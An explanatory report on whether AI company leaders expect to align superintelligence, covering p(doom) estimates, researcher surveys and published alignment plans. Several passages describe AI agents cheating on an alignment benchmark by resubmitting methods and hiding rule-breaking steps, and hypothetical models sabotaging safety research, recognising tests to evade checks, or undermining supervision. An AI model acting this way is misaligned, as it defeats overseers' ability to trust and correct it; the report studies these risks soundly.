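The risk Altman rejected seems to combine two posts from that week. A researcher leaving Anthropic wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no odds. One of his colleagues put the odds of extinction above 10%, but over the next ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. Altman could therefore reject a 10% risk by the end of the decade and still agree with the colleague.

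Taken at face value, his answer means he thinks OpenAI's work so far carries much less than a 10% risk of killing everyone by about 2030. The answer doesn't cover what other companies do, a loss of control that people survive, or anything that happens later. Its second half, that OpenAI "would not" take such a risk, is a promise about conduct.

Altman came closer to giving odds in the past, though he used words rather than numbers. In June 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and in November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. He may have been joking in 2015, since he added that there would be great companies in the meantime.

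| Leader | Date | Odds | Event | Time span | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, through AI itself, misuse or conflict | None given | Podcast interview with Logan Bartlett |
| Musk | February 2025 | 20% | Human "annihilation" by AI | None reported | Possibly Joe Rogan's podcast |
| Pichai | 2025 | "Pretty high" before people respond | A catastrophe of the p(doom) kind | None reported | Lex Fridman's podcast |
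| Amodei | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | Axios conference in Washington |
| Altman | 11 September 2026 | No estimate, but 10% is unacceptable | AI kills everybody | By the end of the decade | Fortune interview |

### What a p(doom) implies about success

Suppose that a catastrophe and success exclude each other, where success means that the leader's own company builds a superintelligence that is aligned and stays aligned. Then:

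P(success) = 1 − P(catastrophe) − P(neither)

A leader with a p(doom) of 20% can put her own company's chance of building aligned superintelligence at 80% at most, but her estimate could be much lower. If she also thinks there is a 25% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence and a 35% chance that another company builds an aligned one, that leaves 20% for her own company, the same as her p(doom).

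The two outcomes could both happen. A superintelligence could be aligned with a developer who uses it to seize power, or criminals could cause a catastrophe with a different AI. If such cases made up 5 of the leader's 20 percentage points, the upper limit on success would rise from 80% to 85%.

A p(doom) rules out an expectation of success only if it is at least 50%, assuming doom and success can't both happen. Musk's and Amodei's figures are far below that, so either man could expect his company to produce aligned superintelligence, or think it quite unlikely, without changing his number.

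Two people with the same p(doom) can also have very different views of alignment. Suppose both put it at 20%, and both think that only a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. If one is certain that superintelligence will arrive, that person gives it a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other thinks it has only a 40% chance of arriving, that person must think it would end in catastrophe half the time if it did. Musk, who in 2025 expected AI smarter than all humans combined within about five years, is presumably closer to the first.

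The exact numbers deserve little weight. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, has given odds of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who uses the figure that way is not implying that success is 90% likely.

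### Testimony from inside the companies

The researcher who left Anthropic was Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives most of the thread.

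This is rare direct testimony about private beliefs. But Coxon named nobody and gave no odds, and a leader could be afraid and still expect to succeed. Coxon also may not have known Anthropic's leaders well, because he had joined from OpenAI only a few months earlier, according to a reporter who interviewed him and then spoke on a programme carried by TPT.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk. If he is right about Anthropic, its staff could continue without expecting success. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, but did not claim that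 it was fake.

According to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei might have meant that he agreed about the danger, the need for companies to coordinate, or both.

The colleague who put the odds of extinction above 10% was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. "More than 10%" is only a minimum, so his estimate could be 12% or 60%. The time span also changed as the figure spread. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it as "within the next decade" in the body but "this decade" in the summary at the top.

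Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to" do so. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He knows the state of the research better than almost anyone, so this is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders have heard a discouraging view from their own staff, but weaker evidence that they share it.

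Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, has more formal power, having joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He is one of very few people with a say over a frontier developer who have said outright what they expect from superintelligence, but he gave no odds that better alignment will arrive in time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as also seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

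Another account from inside Anthropic is a researcher's online essay on why alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. The researcher argued that current models are quite well aligned but that alignment will probably get substantially harder. One reader replied that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders do, and that they can use each aligned model to help align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. The researcher agreed that this approach was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working, but feared that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself instead of with people.

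The researcher also thought that the gap in intelligence between successive models was growing. A second reader objected that capabilities had risen in roughly a straight line on a broad index of benchmark scores. The researcher pointed instead to the length of the tasks that models can complete and to their revenue, both of which had grown exponentially. Neither directly measures how hard it is for people to oversee a model smarter than themselves, so the question remains open.

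The researcher put the chance of catastrophe below 50% for each scenario in the essay, and thought it quite plausible that things would simply work out. The combined risk could still exceed 50%, because the risks accumulate. Three independent scenarios with a 20% chance each would give a combined risk of about 49%, and three with a 30% chance each would give about 66%.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them in Czech. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts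 and says they are not representative. Members of safety teams are heavily overrepresented, and most people who agreed to talk had something they wanted to say.

The interviews do help show that someone's choice to stay or leave reveals little about the odds they give. Nanda stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave otherwise. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A researcher who puts the risk at 50% might stay to bring it down to 49%, while one who puts it at 5% might resign because they think no private company should impose even that risk on everyone else. Coxon's resignation is therefore good evidence that he considered the companies' conduct unacceptable, but poor evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

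### The letter on pacing

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

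The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) was made on 28 July and has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 were anonymous and 70 left a public comment. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

Signing the letter shows that a person wants the option of slowing down, and so presumably thinks there is some chance of needing it. But someone with a p(doom) of 2% could sign as readily as someone at 60%. The letter's opening lines, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, describe a dramatically better future and add that it "is not guaranteed", a claim hardly anyone would dispute.

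OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so employees who signed after that took little risk. A signature would be more informative at a company that opposed the letter. A missing name is even less informative, because the employee may have signed anonymously, worried about a manager's reaction or never seen the letter. The letter confirms that Amodei and Pachocki took the need for a slowdown seriously before the September debate began, but it adds nothing to what they have said about the odds.

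### What surveyed researchers say

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. It collected the answers in December 2024, before the incidents that alarmed the industry in the summer of 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report.

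The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. Of those people, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median has since doubled, while the mean has barely changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the doubling may mean only that a modest share of researchers moved from 5% to 10%.

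With a 10% response rate, the survey's average could be far from the true one. The true average would be about 6% if the researchers who didn't reply would have given an average of 5%, and about 29% if they would have given 30%. People who worry about AI may be more eager to answer a survey about its risks, but so may enthusiasts who want to correct the pessimists.

People also change the result's meaning when they retell it carelessly. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The researchers' 10% also included futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and the question did not ask them to assume that development continues. A researcher who answered 10% might, for example, have meant 3% for extinction and 7% for disempowerment.

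Wording affects forecasts of capability even more. The same researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the researchers' date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two such wordings produced dates more than 69 years apart in the previous survey. A change of wording could therefore easily move a p(doom) from 5% to 10%.

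Other surveys ask about quite different events:

- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but the examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion.
- The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad, by the figures in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).
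- The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put it at 60% to 80%, while others considered it low or refused to guess, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports.

None of these three accounts gives a response rate. The Cybernews poll took place a month after Coxon's resignation, when extinction was in the news, which may have made the answers higher.

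Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question and gave a median of 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. These people had chosen to attend an event about the danger from AI, which probably explains much of the difference but not all of it, because the surveyors had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

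### Why researchers cannot stand in for leaders

These surveys are a poor substitute for the odds that some leaders don't give, because the samples contain few of the relevant people. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Even with a perfect sample of those researchers, we would learn little about what the few people in charge expect.

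Leaders differ from researchers in ways that could push their odds in either direction. They see unpublished results, which may be better or worse than outsiders suppose. People who think disaster is likely would be less inclined to start an AI company, though several founders did so partly because they feared what others would build. Leaders also have some control over the outcome, and people are often too optimistic about things they control. AI Impacts asked about AI from every source, while a leader's expectation about aligned superintelligence is about one company's system.

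Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% are both higher than the surveyed researchers' median of 10%, and only about a quarter of the researchers gave a figure as high as Amodei's. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the estimates cover different events and Amodei's "really, really badly" is broader than extinction or disempowerment. Still, nothing in these numbers suggests that Musk and Amodei are more complacent about the danger than researchers in general. They may simply be more willing to go ahead at the same odds.

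## What the published alignment plans assume

Companies rarely give odds that they will align a superintelligence, but several have published plans for making advanced AI safe. A plan's assumptions suggest what its writers think has to go right, how capable a system they have in mind, and how much time they expect to have. These assumptions are only indirect evidence of whether the writers expect to succeed.

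The Future of Life Institute looked for alignment and control plans at seven companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. None had published a plan with a numerical estimate of its chance of success. The institute found no official strategy documents from the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, although a Zhipu executive had announced a "Superalignment" initiative in May 2024. Everything the institute lists dates from 2025 or earlier.

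### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI popularised the name that Zhipu's executive used. On 5 July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that nobody at the company knew how to steer a superintelligent AI or stop it from going rogue. Developers at the time relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Sutskever and Leike expected this method to fail for superintelligence because people can't reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they are.

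In "Introducing Superalignment" (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. A footnote explained that OpenAI chose to focus on superintelligence rather than AGI because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to aim at the harder target.

They also came close to saying that they expected to succeed. They wrote that success was not guaranteed, but that they were "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". Sutskever led OpenAI's research and sat on its board, so this was a leader's view as well as a researcher's. Their optimism depended on that effort being made, and it covered only the technical problem, not whether a company would apply a solution well.

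The deadline, 5 July 2027, makes the statement unusually easy to test. In another footnote, OpenAI says that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it has been solved, so outsiders can ask those researchers on the day. They may disagree with each other, and OpenAI never said how many of them it had to convince, but a clear failure would be hard to hide. In September 2026, just under ten months before the deadline, Altman told Fortune that no laboratory had solved alignment.

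OpenAI defined its promise of resources much less clearly. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the roughly 25 people remaining.

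Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account supports the claim that the team was short of compute, but not any particular percentage.

According to one source, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large share at the end. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it might have counted work done elsewhere in the company. And the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and OpenAI's total had grown to 800 by the fourth year. If OpenAI used 5 units a year for alignment, it would have been keeping its promise with about 0.6% of its compute that year.

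The optimism of 2023 therefore doesn't show what OpenAI's leaders expect now. It depended on a concerted effort that, by most of these accounts, the company did not fully support, and both people who expressed it have left. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman described a different approach, which Kahn says emphasizes testing models under development much more than theories of how to make future ones safe. Most of the later plans follow that approach.

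### How automated alignment research would work

Sutskever and Leike's main idea, which outlasted their team, was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and have it do most of the alignment work.

1. Developers train an AI system that is about as good at alignment research as a person, and check that they can trust it with the job.
2. They run a great many copies, which propose methods, carry out experiments and write up the results much faster than people could.
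3. People check the results, with help from other AI systems, and decide which methods to use.
4. Developers use those methods to train a somewhat more capable system and to test whether it is aligned.
5. The new system takes over the research, and the cycle repeats until the system is superintelligent.

This approach is attractive because people would have to do most of the alignment work only for the first system, which would be limited enough that they could still follow what it was doing. After that, the amount of alignment research would grow with the AI's capability.

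The difficulty is trusting the system that does the research. Its motives would hardly matter if people could fully check its work. But developers need the system for later problems that are too hard or too numerous for people, and people can't reliably check its work on those problems. A dishonest system could then align its successor with itself, as an Anthropic researcher feared in the essay discussed earlier.

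Sutskever and Leike proposed several ways of dealing with this. AI systems would help people judge the work of other AI systems. Researchers would study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. Automated tools would search the model's behaviour and internals for problems. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. This is a good check because the testers know the right answer beforehand, but it covers only the kinds of misalignment that people know how to create. In a footnote, Sutskever and Leike accepted that a future model might be able to detect and undermine supervision during its own training.

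A system could also mislead people without meaning to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes between deliberate sabotage, failure to find any solution, and research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. Failure to find a solution would be the least dangerous, since developers would know they had failed and could stop. Unnoticed errors would leave them wrongly confident. The paper argues that such errors are likely even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because important parts of alignment research involve "fuzzy" questions with no clear test of a right answer.

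As an invented example, suppose 70% of an AI's safety findings are sound, and human reviewers accept 95% of the sound findings and 20% of the unsound ones. About 8% of the accepted findings will be unsound. If the unsound findings are instead so persuasive that reviewers accept 80% of them, about 27% of the accepted findings will be unsound, but the overall acceptance rate will be 90.5% instead of 72.5%. Reviewers who see the higher rate might well conclude that the research is going better.

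Alignment research also has to keep up with capability research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in safety, while many safety experts fear that alignment would fall behind other capabilities. Capability research may well be easier to automate. An AI trying to make a model better at mathematics can count the problems the model solves, but one trying to make a model trustworthy often has no measure that simple.

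### Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers

Anthropic has since tested part of this programme. In one experiment, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*, its AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. OpenAI's Superalignment team had published its own experiments on weaker models supervising stronger ones in December 2023. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) later tested whether agents could mitigate ten familiar kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs to flatter them, giving in to attempts to get around safety rules, and exploiting loopholes in a task.

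The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable.

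They measured success on each benchmark, or standard test, by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that was honest in 60% of test cases before training and 94% afterwards would have closed 85% of the gap to 100% (34 of 40 percentage points). The agents had to improve the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any value is zero, so an agent could not score well by making large gains on two benchmarks and none on a third.

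The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For nearly every failure, they also worked in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents also beat 28 human safety researchers, who covered seven of the failures and each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for six human proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, so much of the difference came from the weaker human entries. The researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.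 They suggest that agents could find many promising methods for people to refine, at about $4 an hour per agent against the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

In another test, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, which produced the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%. Of the tests in the experiment, this one came closest to the crucial step in the plan, where a system aligns a more capable successor.

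Opus 4.8, acting as a monitor, found that the agents had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some made training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that later models might not. The monitor was also the same model as the agents doing the research, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which is a concern for a plan that depends on running many copies together.

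The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up some alignment research. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, partly because the failures studied were "well-characterized", to use the term in the paper's title. Every failure already had benchmarks, so somebody knew what the right behaviour looked like. Chen and colleagues chose such failures partly for that reason, and contrasted them with harder problems such as finding out what a model really knows. If a superintelligence proposed a new design for a power grid, people might have no way to score its description of the design for honesty.

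The main experiments also used small target models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models that small are very unlikely to fool their testers on purpose, as a far more capable model might. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist, and that it didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The results should make Anthropic's leaders somewhat more confident about aligning their next few models, but they shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the odds of aligning superintelligence.

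### Anthropic's plans for easy and hard cases

Anthropic's strategy documents leave open how hard alignment will be. "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases, and what the company would do in each. In the pessimistic case, AI safety might be unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would be to provide evidence of this and push for a halt, according to the Future of Life Institute. In November 2026, Amodei similarly promised to stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible.

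This strategy works only if Anthropic finds out which case it is in while it can still respond. Anthropic itself would also collect much of the evidence that its own business should stop. The document acknowledges deep uncertainty about which approaches will succeed and gives no odds for the three cases, so readers can learn little from it about what the company's leaders expected.

"Putting up Bumpers" (2025), by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, expresses much more confidence, but about managing agents at roughly the level of human experts, not superintelligence. Bowman argues that developers who can't solve alignment can still catch misalignment and fix it, using many largely independent lines of defence. The most important are audits, in which investigators search a model for signs of misaligned aims. He wrote that even without further breakthroughs this work could "almost entirely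 mitigate" the risk of unwittingly letting misaligned agents at that level cause severe harm.

How many misaligned models the checks catch together depends heavily on whether the checks are independent. Suppose there are four checks and each catches 80% of misaligned models. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss only about 1 misaligned model in 600. But if 5% of misaligned models can fool every check, for example by recognising when they are being tested, then about 5% will get through however good the checks are otherwise. More capable models seem more likely to be able to do this, which is a good reason not to extend Bowman's confidence to superintelligence. He says that the approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

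In a 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei said that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This would help a lot in deciding whether to trust an automated researcher, because people could look for dishonesty inside the system instead of relying on its output. Like Superalignment's goal, this one has a deadline, so it will soon be possible to check, but "reliably" and "most" are vague enough that people could argue at length about whether Anthropic met it. Amodei also described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he didn't say that interpretability would probably win.

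### Google DeepMind's roadmap

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published the longest of these plans, a technical paper of about 80,000 words on preventing severe harm from AGI. DeepMind defines AGI there as systems that perform at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and considers it plausible that they will arrive before 2030. According to the Future of Life Institute, the paper does not cover superintelligence or strong recursive self-improvement.

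The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model not to have misaligned aims. AI systems would help people judge the model's behaviour, and developers would search for situations in which the training might fail. The second is to limit the damage if training fails anyway, by restricting the model's access and monitoring what it does.

Google DeepMind intends to make this work on today's models and recheck it at each new level of capability. That would succeed only if capability grows in steps small enough that a check at one level is informative about the next. A sudden jump in capability could let a model get past both lines of defence before anyone had tested them against it.

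In the October 2023 interview described earlier, Shane Legg said that containing a really capable system was probably not a winning strategy. The company's second line of defence is a form of containment, which is consistent with his view because the paper covers systems that people might still be able to contain. But if Legg is right, the plan can't simply be extended to superintelligence.

Google DeepMind calls its paper "a roadmap rather than a solution" and lists many open research problems in it. In 2024 the company's safety team had said more bluntly that its existing research bets didn't necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing the risk. Neither statement predicts that Google DeepMind will align a superintelligence.

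### OpenAI's posts of autumn 2026

OpenAI returned to automated alignment research in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. It announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also work on safety and alignment.

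The intern is still far from the automated researcher that Sutskever and Leike wanted. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue and judged the results.

The post also says that OpenAI does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), an admission that journalists and critics have often quoted. This is narrower than saying that OpenAI doesn't know how to align superintelligence, because it concerns AI that improves itself without people, and a developer might conceivably build a limited superintelligence by a slower route. The word "yet" also leaves room for optimism. But OpenAI discusses full recursive self-improvement more than any other route to superintelligence,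 so the admission covers an important part of the problem.

OpenAI added that it "cannot assume" alignment will keep pace with capabilities, and that it would slow down or stop if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. In a later post that month, it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI presents these as conditions for going ahead but doesn't say how likely it is to meet them.

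OpenAI makes quite similar admissions in its 2023 and 2026 posts. In 2023 it set a deadline for alignment and said only that superintelligence could arrive this decade. The 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, sets a date for the automated AI researcher but none for alignment, and it doesn't mention the earlier deadline of July 2027. OpenAI's stated confidence about aligning superintelligence therefore seems to have fallen. However, the 2026 post has no named author, so the change may have more to do with who was writing than with any one leader's beliefs.

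OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), which deals with the training of its current models, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the paper calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, whereas engineers who write a safety case for an aircraft have a much better idea of how it can fail.

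The guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor a model, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the details:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes, and should penalise attempts to hack the test environment.
- They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training has to stop.
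- The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it.
- A live monitor should be able to pause a run before the model does harm.

These are sensible precautions against faults that developers have already seen. They apply only during reinforcement learning, not when a model is in use, and OpenAI doesn't present them as a way to align superintelligence.

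OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that because the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, it trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These tests are most convincing when the attackers are at least as capable as the model OpenAI wants to contain. A new model may be stronger than any of the attackers, which is presumably why the September guidelines recommend using copies of it saved during training.

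The table compares the main plans.

| Plan | What has to go right | Whether it covers superintelligence | Odds or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment (July 2023) | A concerted effort produces an AI researcher that people can trust | Yes | July 2027; "optimistic", but no odds |
| Anthropic, "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) | Anthropic learns how hard alignment is in time to respond | It covers existential risk in general | No odds |
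| Google DeepMind, technical paper (April 2025) | Capability grows in small steps, and people can re-check safety at each one | No | AGI plausible before 2030; no odds of success |
| Anthropic, "Putting up Bumpers" (2025) | The checks don't all fail for the same reason | No, only agents at about human-expert level | Strong confidence in words; no odds |
| OpenAI, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) | Alignment keeps pace with automated research, or OpenAI stops | Indirectly, through recursive self-improvement | March 2028 for an automated AI researcher; no date or odds for alignment |
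| OpenAI, *Towards safety cases* (September 2026) | Developers can document that a training run is safe | No, only current frontier training | None |

### Whether the work addresses superintelligence

Several of these plans stop at roughly human-level AI, and some people think most safety research does too. *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety, says that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. The exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, and some scattered researchers. It says most others in the field study what models can do, assess risks, work on policy, or try to make current models behave.

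They weren't calling this a mistake, and neither worked on alignment. They later added that their title was needlessly provocative, and that much or perhaps all of the other work also aims, less directly, at a future with aligned superintelligent AI.

One respondent estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on how to supervise models, how they generalise and what happens inside them. The respondent expects many of those techniques to remain important as AI becomes more powerful. In their view, researchers could align slightly superhuman systems first and keep improving their methods as they go. They also agreed that the field underrates more fundamental research, because the incremental methods might break down during an intelligence explosion or never work very well.

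People disagree partly about what counts as solving alignment. Some want methods that would work on an AI of any capability. Others want methods that work on the earliest superintelligent systems. These might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems then had time to work out how to align their successors. This easier goal relies on automated alignment research, so anyone who doubts that an AI can be trusted to do that research will also doubt that the easier goal is enough.

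The deeper disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will apply to superintelligence. The sceptics argue that researchers who try to align current systems will choose whatever works best now, and that much of it works only because the models are weak. Some also object that nobody can safely learn by trial and error on a superintelligence, since the first serious error might leave no chance to correct it. The usual answer is that most sciences began with experiments and a partial theory, and that researchers can experiment a lot before any system becomes that dangerous.

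The participants argued about early nuclear reactors as a test of this. One said that physicists had built the first experimental piles without a developed theory. Another replied that the physicists already knew the most important thing, that a chain reaction would grow exponentially once each generation of neutrons produced a larger one, even though they couldn't calculate that point from first principles. They could therefore experiment fairly safely below it. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of how close they are to a comparable point, which seems a real weakness in the case for learning by experiment, though it doesn't show that their experiments are useless.

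A leader who believes that the lessons will carry over can see the companies' incremental research as direct progress, and may expect aligned superintelligence without having a separate plan for it. A leader who doubts it could fund the same research because nothing better is available. Another participant pointed out that people inside the companies may have private evidence about whether the lessons will carry over. But they also have stronger incentives to believe that their own work will be enough.

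## Whether company conduct fits the stated beliefs

What a company does is sometimes better evidence of its leaders' expectations than what they say, because executives can say almost anything with few consequences. But the fact that these companies are trying to build superintelligence is only weak evidence about whether their leaders expect it to be aligned.

### Why building does not show confidence

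Suppose a leader thinks the world has a 30% chance of a good outcome if her company takes part and a 25% chance if it abstains. She expects failure either way, but she has a reason to build because taking part adds five percentage points. Another leader might put the chance at 90% if his company takes part and 92% if it abstains. He expects success, but if he cares only about the outcome, he should close his company.

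Someone who cares only about the outcome should take part if:

P(good outcome | company takes part) > P(good outcome | company abstains)

The choice depends on the difference between the two probabilities, while the leader's expectation depends on how high they are.

Optimists can satisfy this condition too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) guessed that Amodei might see about an 80% chance of things going right if Anthropic moves quickly, and only about 60% if somebody else does. Someone with those estimates would expect success but make the same choice as the leader who expects failure.

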